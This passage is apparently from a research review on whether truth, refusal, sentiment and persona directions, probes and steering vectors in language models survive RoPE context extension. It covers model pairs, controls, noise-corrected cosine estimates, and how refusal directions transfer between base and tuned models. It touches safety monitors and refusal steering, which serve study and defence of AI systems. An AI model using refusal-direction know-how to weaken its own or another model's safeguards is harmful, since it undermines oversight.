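Dong and colleagues' figures are also averages over 8,192 positions of ordinary text, and in the comparison with MMLU they are averaged over all layers too. A refusal direction comes from one layer and a few positions at the end of a chat prompt. Those positions make up a tiny part of the average, so they could have changed much more or much less than 0.95 suggests.

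## Choosing model pairs and controls

To isolate the effect of context extension, a team needs an extended model that started from the original's exact weights and was changed only by rescaling RoPE and training further on ordinary text. Few public models meet both conditions, and developers often record any other changes only in model cards, configuration files or commit logs.

### Public candidates

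Among chat models, the closest match is the first version of Gradient AI's extension of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 262K tokens. Hugging Face's *Llama 3 8B Instruct 262k GGUF* preserves the original model card, which describes two stages of training. Gradient first raised the RoPE base to 15.3 million and trained the model for 30 steps on 63 million tokens, in sequences of 64K. It then raised the base to 207.1 million and trained for 24 steps on 101 million tokens, in sequences of 262K. Both stages used text built from SlimPajama.

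The commit history of Gradient's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k* shows new weight files and a new configuration on 4 May 2024. That month, michaelfeil also edited the model card, in *Update readme*, to mention fine-tuning on a chat dataset. The current version includes this chat training, so a team should pin a revision from April and check that its RoPE base is 207.1 million.

This may also affect the hidden-state figures in the previous section. Dong and colleagues list a base of 280 million for the 262K model, so they probably measured the later weights. If so, chat training could explain part of the gap between that model's cosine of 0.91 and 1.

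Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, offer more options. Peng and colleagues extended Llama-2 with YaRN, and according to the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), training at 64K was enough to reach 128K. Lu, Yan and colleagues extended a single Llama-2-7B checkpoint from 4K to 32K with position interpolation, NTK scaling, YaRN and several other methods (*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, 2024). They used the same 1 billion tokens and training recipe for each method, and released the checkpoints. This makes the checkpoints well suited to comparing rescaling methods, although the team tuned the scale factor only for NTK scaling.

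OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a pair from a single training run. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the intermediate checkpoints with *Olmo 3*, including those from before and after the long-context stage. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) confirms that this stage used YaRN. It trained the 7B model on 50 billion tokens, about 300 times as many as Gradient used, so directions could drift far more for reasons unrelated to RoPE.

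The Qwen 1M model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct share an ancestor, but neither descends from the other. To build the 1M model, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025, *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*) started from an intermediate checkpoint of the Qwen2.5 base model, extended its context in stages, and then ran their own instruction tuning.

| Pair | Rotary settings | Window | Training tokens | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
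| Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gradient 262K, April 2024 | Base 500,000 → 207.1 million | 8K → 262K | 164 million | None listed on the card |
| The same pair, from 4 May 2024 | Base 500,000 → about 280 million | 8K → 262K | Total unclear | Chat fine-tuning |
| Llama-2-7B and its YaRN versions | YaRN, s = 16 or 32 | 4K → 64K or 128K | About 1.7 billion for the 64K run | None known; base models |
| Llama-2-7B and the versions by Lu, Yan and colleagues | Position interpolation, NTK or YaRN | 4K → 32K | 1 billion | Running average of weights; base models |
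| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 1M version | Base 1 million and 10 million | Trained at 32K and 262K; used up to 128K and 1M | Not published in the report | Separate instruction tuning and preference training |
| Phi-3-mini 4K and 128K | LongRoPE in the 128K model | 4K and 128K | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OLMo 3 7B before and after its long-context stage | YaRN | 8K → 64K | 50 billion | New data mix, 34% long and 66% short |

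The Phi-3-mini row is provisional. The context windows come from the models' names, and the extension method comes from the LongRoPE poster. The poster does not establish whether Microsoft tuned the two chat models separately, so a team should find that out before using the pair.

The April revision of Gradient's model is the best starting point for studying refusal and personas. The Llama-2 models from the controlled study are more useful for truth and sentiment, because a team can test several rescaling methods on the same base.

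### Why version pairs cannot isolate the extension

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 look like another good pair, because the window grows from 8K to 128K while the architecture stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares seven configuration fields across such pairs, including the RoPE base, the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Only two of these fields differ between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the RoPE scaling and the maximum number of positions.

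However, a configuration file does not record training, and Llama 3.1's weights also reflect everything else Meta did between the releases. Meta has not released a checkpoint from just before or just after the extension. The chat version of Llama 3.1 also adds a default system message, so different text precedes the same user prompt. The Mistral-7B-Instruct update from v0.1 to v0.2 raises the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1 million, but it also removes the *sliding window*, which limits each token to attending to the previous 4,096 tokens.

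Version pairs are still useful when a direction survives the whole update, because it has then probably survived the context extension too, unless two changes happened to cancel out. If the direction moves, we cannot tell from the pair which change moved it.

A stage that developers call long-context extension can combine several changes. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage that raises the RoPE base to 8 million, adds YaRN and switches to a new data mix at the same time. A second stage then trains on 37 billion tokens of science, mathematics and code to recover skills that can decline in the first. A checkpoint saved between the two stages would therefore be a better choice of extended model for the comparison than the final one.

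### A five-model design

Even a clean pair shows only the total change. To find out where the change came from, a team needs five models:

1. The *original* model.
2. The *rescaled* model, which has the original weights and the new RoPE settings but no further training.
3. The *short-trained* model, which keeps the old RoPE settings and trains on as many tokens as the extension used, with no text longer than the old window.
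4. The *extended* model.
5. The *repeat*, a second extended model made with the same recipe and another random seed.

Fine-tuning starts from fixed weights, so the seed mainly determines which texts the model sees and in what order.

| Contrast | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Original and rescaled | The effect of the new rotary settings while the weights stay fixed |
| Original and short-trained | The drift from the same amount of ordinary training |
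| Rescaled and extended | The effect of training under the new settings, including any compensation for them |
| Short-trained and extended | The effect of the new settings and longer texts together, beyond ordinary training |
| Extended and repeat | The variation between runs of the same recipe |
| Original and extended | The total change that an old probe or steering vector has to withstand |

Suppose the truth direction in the extended model is 9 degrees away from the original one. If the short-trained model's direction has also moved by 8 degrees, and the extended model and the repeat are 7 degrees apart, there is little sign that the longer window matters. If both angles are only 2 degrees, the extension accounts for most of the change. The team should compare the short-trained and extended models directly rather than subtract one angle from another, because the two rotations can go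 in different directions.

Dong and colleagues measured hidden states in the original, rescaled and extended models, but not in a model trained further on short sequences or in a repeat training run. A billion tokens of ordinary training might also have lowered the cosine to about 0.95, so their measurements cannot show how much of the remaining difference is due to extension.

The short-trained model is a good control only if its training closely matches the extension. The team can cut the extension's long documents into pieces of at most 8K tokens, so that both models train on the same text, and use the same learning rate and number of tokens per step. The two models would still differ in both rotary settings and text length. A sixth model, with the new rotary settings but trained on the short pieces, would separate their effects.

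One public model, *Llama 3 8B 64K* by winglian, comes close to a control trained without rescaling. Winglian reports that training used 300 million tokens from texts of 6K to 8K tokens and left the RoPE base at 500,000. However, the training method, PoSE, skips position numbers ahead to imitate longer inputs, so the model is not a pure short-text control. Winglian also raised the base to 2 million after training, so a team would have to set it back to 500,000.

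The rescaled model requires only a configuration edit, which leaves three models to train. Lu, Yan and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs. A team that reuses one of their extended models has to train only the short-trained model and the repeat. Heavy extension costs much more. The long-context stage of OLMo 3 32B took about a day on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or roughly $49,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume.

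### Extending before or after instruction tuning

Developers can extend the context window of a chat model, or extend a base model and instruction-tune it afterwards. The order matters for refusal and persona directions because instruction tuning largely shapes how a model refuses and what character it adopts.

The refusal training behind Gradient's April model took place once, before the context extension, so both models in the pair share it. Any difference in their refusal directions must have arisen later, during rescaling or further training.

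With the second order, the two chat models come from separate tuning runs. Yang and colleagues tuned their long-context model in two stages. The first was close to the tuning of the other Qwen2.5 models, with examples of up to 32K tokens and the same number of steps. The second mixed short examples with examples of up to 262K tokens. Even if the data had been identical, the two runs would have started from different weights. If the refusal directions of the two Qwen models were 30 degrees apart, either the context extension or the separate tuning runs might have caused the difference.

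A team could solve this problem by tuning the original and the extended base model several times each, then checking whether concept directions differ more between the two groups than within them. Extending a chat model is simpler for most teams.

Comparing the two base models before any tuning does not help much with refusal. The standard method records hidden states at the chat-template tokens after the instruction, and a base model may never have trained on those tokens. OLMo 3 is a borderline case because its training before the extension included instruction data, but Ettinger and colleagues separated the messages with blank lines and did not introduce the special chat tokens until later.

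A pair of base models gives a fair comparison for sentiment, because Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no instruction tuning. Base models also give a fair comparison for truth, as long as both can distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

Some developers extend a chat model's context window and then tune the model again. AMD's *Introducing Instella-Long* describes a 3-billion-parameter chat model that went through two phases of long-context training, followed by new instruction and preference tuning. The first phase extended its window from 4K to 64K tokens. NVIDIA's *From 128K to 4M* describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1 billion tokens for windows of up to 4 million tokens, then instruction-tuning it. Only a checkpoint from before the second round of tuning would be comparable with the original chat model.

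The first order also risks weakening the model's safety training, because ordinary web text contains few refusals and Shire and Kim cite evidence that fine-tuning even on harmless data can have this effect. The short-trained model has the same exposure to web text, so it can show how much of any change in refusal comes from that exposure.

### Confounds to check

Before comparing directions, a team should rule out these differences between the two models:

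- **Chat template.** A new default system message changes the hidden states even if the weights are the same. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 differ in this way, as do the chat versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. The team should convert each prompt to tokens once, with one template, and give both models the same sequence.
- **Tokenizer.** If the two models split words differently, the same position no longer refers to the same piece of text. Mistral-7B-Instruct grew from 32,000 to 32,768 vocabulary entries between v0.2 and v0.3, and Shire and Kim left that pair out of their main results. Comparing the token numbers for every prompt will reveal such differences.
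- **Numerical precision.** Both models should run in the same number format. The GGUF copy that preserves Gradient's first model card is itself quantised, so it is the wrong file to test. The type of GPU seems to matter much less. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, but a frozen probe's false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value.
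- **Attention implementation.** Both models should use full, exact attention. Qwen recommends custom software with sparse attention, which skips part of the calculation, for its 1M model. According to FriendliAI's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1M*, a copy of the model card, other software may lose accuracy beyond 262,144 tokens. Short prompts do not need the custom software. A sliding window of 4,096 tokens has no effect on them either.
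- **Rescaling that depends on input length.** Besides the dynamic scaling described earlier, this includes LongRoPE models such as Phi-3-mini-128K, which store separate factors for short and long inputs, and Qwen's inference-time extension, which leaves short inputs alone. If the rotary settings for a short prompt are the same as before, the original and rescaled models should produce identical hidden states, which makes a useful test of the software. In the widely used Transformers library, the longest input in a batch can switch the factors for every other input, so short and long prompts should run separately. A long generated answer can also cross the threshold partway through, which matters for persona vectors.

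## Estimating both directions and measuring the angle between them

Once a team has a clean model pair, it can estimate the concept direction in the original and the extended model and compute the cosine between the two estimates. The result is easy to misread because each estimate comes from a limited number of prompts, and two estimates of the same direction differ even within one model. With 100 examples per class and a realistic amount of noise, a direction that has not moved can appear to have turned by 48 degrees.

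The following procedure allows for this error:

1. Choose positive and negative prompts for the concept, all shorter than the old window, and convert them to tokens once.
2. Choose the token position (or span of tokens) at which to record the residual stream, and use it in both models.
3. Split the prompts at random into halves A and B, each with n examples per class.
4. At every layer, compute the difference in means for each half in each model. This gives four vectors: v₀ᴬ and v₀ᴮ in the original model, v₁ᴬ and v₁ᴮ in the extended one.
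5. Compute the cosine of v₀ᴬ with v₁ᴮ and of v₀ᴮ with v₁ᴬ, and average them. This is the observed cosine between the models.
6. Compute the cosine of v₀ᴬ with v₀ᴮ and of v₁ᴬ with v₁ᴮ. These are the split-half reliabilities, R₀ and R₁.
7. Compare the observed cosine with chance, divide it by √(R₀R₁), and resample the prompts to get an interval.

### Prompts, positions and text

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, because the same concept set against a different opposite can give a different direction. For this reason, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) treat each pair of concept and opposite as the unit in *From Stories to Features*. They generated matched stories for 1,036 pairs, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking.

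They also ran the same stories through Qwen3-8B in five formats, for example as bare text or as an assistant's reply, and compared the resulting vectors. The average cosines ranged from about 0.92 to 0.97. That is close enough for their purposes, but a cosine of 0.92 is an angle of 23 degrees. A team that changed the format between models could mistake that difference for an effect of context extension.

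The texts in the two classes should also be similar in length, to keep positional differences out of the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues drop the first 50 tokens of each story and average over the rest. Averaging over many tokens removes some noise, so a refusal direction taken from a single template position will probably need more prompts than a direction averaged over story tokens.

When a team extracts a persona direction, the two models may write different answers, and different text can produce a different direction. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built two steering vectors to make models acknowledge hints in the prompt, one from the model's own responses and one from templated responses. At the same layer, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01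 in Qwen-3.5 9B. A team should therefore save one set of answers and feed it to both models. It can then repeat the measurement with each model's own answers.

The difference in means, v, is a better choice here than the weights of a trained probe. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that the corrected direction Σ⁻¹v agrees with v when both classes vary equally in all directions, but generally not otherwise. If v points at 45 degrees between two axes and the variance along the second axis rises from 1 to 4, the corrected direction turns by 31 degrees, although neither class average has moved. For steering, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) adds a proof that the difference in means is the single shift that brings negative examples closest to positive ones in average squared distance.

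Finally, the team should store an identifier with every hidden state. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports re-running four checks because the software had saved vectors in order of prompt length, which caused them to be matched to the wrong prompts. The median result of one check, which measured how quickly vectors converge, did not change after the fix, so a stable direction does not guarantee correct labels.

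### The chance level

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 4,096 this is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations above chance, but it still corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. A cosine above chance shows only that the extended model has kept some trace of the old direction.

Reporting an effect as a multiple of chance is misleading too. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares removing a concept direction with removing random directions in 29 models. The concept direction accounted for 66.3% of the separation between classes on average and a random one for 0.07%, which is close to 1/d, where d is the model's width. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the ratio between the two, even if the concept direction accounts for no more of the separation.

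The figure of 0.016 is also correct only if noise spreads evenly over all dimensions, which it doesn't in real models because of the "rogue" dimensions mentioned earlier. If the noise is equivalent to an even spread over 50 dimensions, the differences in means of two meaningless contrasts have a typical cosine of 1/√50, or about 0.14. A team can measure this chance level directly by shuffling the positive and negative labels separately in each model, recomputing the cosine, and repeating both steps several hundred times.

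Shuffling also tests whether there is a direction to compare. If there is, the real difference in means should be much longer than the shuffled ones. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, the real profile was 10.7 times as long as the 95th percentile of a scrambled control.

### The noise ceiling

The upper limit matters more, because a team that hopes to reuse a direction wants to know whether the cosine is effectively 1. Suppose the true difference between the class averages has length 1, and the variances of the hidden states within each class sum to 25 over all dimensions. A typical example then lies 5 units from its class average.

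The average of n examples has a total variance of 25/n, and the difference between two such averages has a total variance of 50/n. The estimated direction is therefore v + e, where the error e has a squared length of about 50/n. A second estimate from other examples is v + e′. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to v, so

(v + e)·(v + e′) ≈ |v|² = 1

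while each estimate has a squared length of about 1 + 50/n. Their cosine is approximately

R = 1/(1 + 50/n)

| Examples per class | Expected cosine | Apparent rotation of an unchanged direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 71° |
| 100 | 0.67 | 48° |
| 500 | 0.91 | 25° |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 8° |

The constant 50 is only an illustration, and the actual value depends on the concept, the model and the layer. In several 8–9B models, Scherbakov and colleagues found an agreement of 0.39–0.47 between independently extracted vectors with 8 stories per pole, and 0.91–0.93 with 128. A constant of about 11 fits both results. Vectors from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per pole had an agreement of 0.994–0.995, slightly higher than the 0.98 this constant predicts, perhaps because the halves had a similar mix of languages and genres.

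A probe can be accurate long before its direction is stable. With 8 stories per pole, the vectors already had a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93 on new stories. So high accuracy in both models is not evidence that the team has measured either direction precisely.

Published figures can also overstate convergence. Braun tested 36 behaviour datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that vectors from 150 samples mostly had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 samples. Those 500 included the 150, so the two vectors shared some of their noise. Under the same noise model, a cosine of 0.95 in this design corresponds to only about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150 samples.

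The correction divides the observed cosine by what the noise would allow:

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(R₀R₁)

Suppose a team observes a cosine of 0.62 with n = 100, and both reliabilities are 0.67. Without correction, the apparent rotation is about 52 degrees. The corrected cosine is 0.62/0.67, or about 0.93, which gives an angle of roughly 22 degrees. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same kind of correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, to correlations between steering effects.

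The formula needs both reliabilities because context extension may shrink the class difference. If it halves the length of v and leaves the noise unchanged, R₁ falls from 0.67 to 0.33 at n = 100, and the observed cosine is 0.47 even if the direction has not turned. Correcting with both reliabilities gives the true cosine of 1, while correcting with R₀ alone would give 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees.

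The same problem affects the gain. The raw lengths of the two vectors would be 1.22 and 0.87, which suggests a gain of 0.71 when it is really 0.5. The dot product of the two halves, v₀ᴬ·v₀ᴮ or v₁ᴬ·v₁ᴮ, estimates the squared length without the added noise, so the gain is

g = √(v₁ᴬ·v₁ᴮ / v₀ᴬ·v₀ᴮ)

These reliabilities apply to directions estimated from half the prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2R/(1 + R), which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to repeated trials of a model, estimates the reliability of a direction from all the prompts. For example, a half-sample reliability of 0.67 becomes 0.80. Correcting a cosine between half-sample directions still requires the half-sample reliabilities.

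### Why the models need different halves

Estimating both directions from the same prompts makes them look more similar than they are. The two models represent a given prompt in much the same way, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated. For example, if half A happens to contain several unusually long or emotional true statements, they will shift v₀ᴬ and v₁ᴬ the same way.

Let c be the true cosine between two directions of equal length, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. With shared prompts, the observed cosine is about

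(c + 50ρ/n)/(1 + 50/n)

When a direction rotates by 60 degrees, the true cosine c is 0.5. With n = 100, ρ = 0.9 and shared prompts, the observed cosine is 0.63. Dividing by 0.67 gives 0.95, and the team would conclude that the direction had turned by only 18 degrees. With separate halves, the observed cosine is 0.33, and the correction recovers the true value of 0.5. If the direction had not turned at all, shared prompts would give a corrected cosine of 1.45, which is impossible. A corrected cosine far above 1 usually means that the halves were not independent.

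Near-duplicates cause the same problem. Two prompts that differ only in one name belong in the same half. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, wrote many versions of a prompt about each of 768 patients, and kept all versions for one patient together when they divided the data to test their probes. A team could likewise keep together statements about the same city, or requests adapted from the same harmful instruction.

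### Confidence intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much the corrected cosine depends on which prompts were sampled. The team draws prompts with replacement within each class and half, recomputes all four vectors, both reliabilities and the corrected cosine, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the corrected cosines is the 95% interval. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used 1,000 draws for some of their intervals, and they warn that most of their item-level tests don't account for several items sharing a question. If the prompts come in such groups, the team should resample whole groups.

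The bootstrap should use the corrected cosine, not the raw one. Resampling adds more noise to each vector, so at n = 100 the raw cosine for an unchanged direction drops from about 0.67 to about 0.50 in the bootstrap samples, and the resulting interval may not contain the original estimate. Resampling also lowers the reliabilities, so the effect largely cancels out in the corrected cosine. The resampling must stay within each half, since otherwise the same prompt could end up in both.

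Splitting the prompts randomly into halves adds some noise. A team can reduce it by averaging over many splits, as Nguyen and colleagues did with 500. The spread between splits is not a confidence interval, though, because every split reuses the same prompts.

An interval that includes 1 doesn't prove that the direction is unchanged. For example, an interval from 0.85 to 1 allows any angle up to 32 degrees. When the reliabilities are below about 0.5, the correction more than doubles both the observed value and its error, so collecting more prompts is better than relying on the formula.

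### Choosing a layer

The simplest approach is to compare each layer of the original model with the same layer of the extended model and report the angle at every layer. If the team needs a single layer for a probe or steering vector, it should choose that layer using the original model and prompts held out from the comparison. Picking the largest or smallest angle from 32 layers would overstate or understate the change.

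Choosing the best layer separately in each model is also risky. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer with the highest AUROC on test data for each setting. The training AUROC was 1.00 everywhere, because the hidden states had more dimensions than there were training examples, and they call their selection rule weak. For four types of hint in Gemma-3 12B, they ended up with layers 7, 12, 15 and 41, and the vector from layer 7 did not align with the other three. When they built vectors from templated text at layer 24 for all four hints, the average cosine was 0.88. The two comparisons used different kinds of text as well as different layers, so the choice of layer may not explain all of the difference.

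A drop in cosine at one layer can also mean that the extended model forms the concept at a slightly earlier or later layer. In a table of cosines between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, the highest values would then lie next to the diagonal. In the early layers, before the model represents whether a statement is true, the reliabilities may be close to chance. The corrected cosine is meaningless there, so the team should leave those layers out.

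### Concepts with several directions

Some concepts need more than one direction. Refusal may be one of them, given the 11 distinct category directions mentioned earlier. Comparing such directions one by one can suggest a rotation that makes no difference to the concept as a whole. For example, two kinds of refusal might lie along perpendicular directions a and b in the original model, and along (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 in the extended one. Each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with its old version, but both pairs span the same plane.

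Principal angles compare the planes themselves, or subspaces of any dimension k. The team turns the k directions from each model into k perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of Q₀ and Q₁, and computes the singular values of the k × k matrix Q₀ᵀQ₁. The largest singular value is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the cosine of the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. In the example above, both singular values are 1, so both angles are zero.

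The chance level rises with the number of directions, k. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the largest singular value is roughly 2√(k/d), which is 0.10 for 11 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The noise ceiling also changes, since the smallest singular values often reflect weak directions that the data barely determine. The correction for a single cosine does not apply to these singular values, so the team should compute the same singular values between halves A and B within each model and use them as the ceiling.

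### Why the angle does not settle function

Even an exact angle would not show how well the old direction works in the extended model. For a probe, the result also depends on how much the hidden states vary along the new part of its axis. Braun measures this with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by their typical standard deviation. For a probe with weights w,

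d′ = w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(wᵀΣw)

If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A native probe with d′ = 2 has an AUROC of 0.921. If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe 30 degrees away from it has d′ = 2 cos 30° = 1.73 and an AUROC of 0.890.

When the variances are unequal, the same 30-degree angle can barely affect the probe or ruin it. In the table, the standard deviation is fixed at 1 along the native direction and varies along the perpendicular direction towards which the old probe tilts.

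| Standard deviation along the perpendicular direction | AUROC of a probe 30° off |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.595 |

A team can therefore learn more by computing d′ for both v₀ and v₁ on the extended model's hidden states than by measuring the angle alone. The section on testing old probes covers the separate question of whether the old threshold still suits those scores.

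Almost perpendicular directions can also give similar scores. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares directions learned from two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. The directions had a cosine of 0.033, but their scores had a correlation of 0.610. A small shared component is enough to produce this. If two unit vectors share only a component of 0.18 along one direction, and the standard deviation of the hidden states is 6.8 times as large along that direction as along any perpendicular one, the cosine is 0.03 and the correlation is about 0.61.

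The clearest evidence on steering comes from Gupta and colleagues, who studied *caving*, in which a model gives a wrong answer because the prompt hints at it. They computed the average difference in hidden states between a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the base model, and added this vector to the base model at one layer. They then tried two other vectors whose cosines with it were similar.

| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the fine-tuning vector, layers 12 and 14 | Caving rate |
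|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning vector | 1 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Effect of eight earlier dialogue turns | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning vector from prompts that are not multiple-choice | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Random vector | – | 0.18 and 0.17 |

At layer 12, the vector from other prompts was closer to the fine-tuning vector than the dialogue vector was, yet it produced far less caving. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the cosine alone provides little information. The vectors may also have differed in length, which affects steering but not the cosine.

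Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which vectors built by optimisation were almost perpendicular to the difference-in-means vectors but had comparable effects. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured those cosines on the GPQA benchmark, where steering Gemma-3 12B with the difference-in-means vector raised the rate of acknowledged hints by only 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.09. Two vectors with little effect will have comparable effects whatever their directions. Their BBH vector is a better example, because it worked on MMLU despite having a cosine of 0.04 with the MMLU vector, although the two came from different layers.

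A team that wants to keep using an old steering vector therefore has to test it by generating text. It can scale v₀, v₁ and a random vector to the same length, add each one separately at the same layer of the extended model, and compare the model's answers on prompts that it did not use to estimate v₀ or v₁.

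## What is known for truth, refusal, sentiment and persona directions

A limited search of preprints found no direct comparison of any of the four concept directions before and after context extension alone, although a forum post or company blog could contain one. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from instruction tuning. Instruction tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its rotary settings, so it can show how well a direction withstands further training but not how RoPE rescaling affects it. The next section covers tests of safety monitors across model releases, some of which changed the rotary settings.

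### The closest thing to a direct test

One experiment does seem to span a context extension. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints saved during the training of the OLMo-3-7B base model, then used them to steer later versions of the model, including the finished Instruct model. In the OLMo 3 recipe, the long-context stage comes after the main pretraining and before instruction tuning, so a vector from an early checkpoint would have had to survive nearly all of pretraining, the YaRN extension and three rounds of post-training.

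Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors first appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints still shifted the Instruct model's answers towards the corresponding trait, and vectors from later checkpoints tended to have a larger effect. They scaled every vector to a fixed fraction of the average residual-stream norm in the steered model, so differences in scale between checkpoints don't explain the result. Since the early vectors still worked after all the later training, they probably survived the context extension.

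The experiment measured only the change in trait score relative to no steering, so it shows that an old vector still works but not how much better a vector extracted from the extended model would be. OLMo 3 is also a mild case of context extension. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), OLMo 3's developers rescaled RoPE only in the layers with full attention, not in the sliding-window layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has full attention throughout, rescaling affects every layer.

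The checkpoints from immediately before and after the long-context stage are both public, so a team could run a more precise test on the same model by extracting persona vectors from each.

### Truth

The most detailed evidence on truth comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two instruction-tuned models made separately from it, Meta's Instruct model and Tulu 3 SFT. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 SFT by supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

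In each model, Du and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between true and false statements at the last input token in layer 12. They used six sets of statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. To score a probe on one set, they computed its direction from the other five, so each score also reflects how well the direction generalises to a new topic.

They also tested steering by adding or subtracting the direction while the model judged whether a statement was TRUE or FALSE. Let P be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The score is the shift in P divided by the largest possible shift. If P averages −0.8 on false statements and steering raises it to 0.82, the shift is 1.62 out of a possible 1.8, which gives a score of 0.9.

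The table shows the results on the Instruct model. The transferred direction comes from the base model.

| Test set | Probe accuracy, native | Probe accuracy, transferred | Steering effect, native | Steering effect, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
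| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On average, the transferred probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the native one. It was 0.7 points more accurate on the Tulu model and 1.9 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct. A native direction is not guaranteed to do better here, because the test topics differ from the ones it was computed on. The differences are also small. On the cities set, 1.26 points corresponds to about 19 of 1,496 statements.

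These accuracies depend on a threshold, so they also provide evidence about offsets in the hidden states. The paper's probe formula does not re-centre the hidden states for each model. If the code doesn't either, the original threshold worked on the tuned models with no visible loss of accuracy.

Du and colleagues describe the truth directions of the three models as remarkably similar, but they report the cosines only in a colour-coded chart without numbers. It is also not entirely clear what the direction measures, because the paper describes the prompts inconsistently. According to the main text, each prompt contained four worked examples, and they recorded the hidden state just before the model answered TRUE or FALSE, but an appendix describes the prompts as bare statements. If the main text is right, the direction may partly represent the word the model is about to write, which would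 make the result less relevant to a probe applied to ordinary statements.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues copied whole hidden states, rather than a single direction, from one model into another while the second model judged a statement. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned models, but states from the tuned models often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. If context extension does the same, tools built for the base model should keep working on the extended model but could miss representations that the extension added.

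Truth and sentiment directions can carry over between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted a linear map between two models' hidden states on neutral text and used it to transfer probes for both. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. If a native probe scored 95% on a task where chance is 50%, a transferred one would score roughly 86–91%.

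In 11 of 12 model pairs, steering transferred less well than probing, with the difference-in-means direction keeping a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its accuracy. An original model and its context-extended version should be much more alike than the models in these pairs, so both steering and probing should transfer better between them.

### Refusal

Du and colleagues got a very different result for refusal. They found each model's refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, added it to the hidden states while the model read 100 harmless prompts, and counted the answers that began with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

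| Steered model | No steering | Native direction | Direction from its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the Instruct direction, and it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse only 8 of the 100 harmless prompts. The direction from the Tulu model, which a different organisation had separately tuned from the same base model, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse 98 of them. The two tuned models' directions were therefore almost interchangeable for inducing refusal, but the Tulu direction was less effective than the Instruct model's own direction at weakening refusal.

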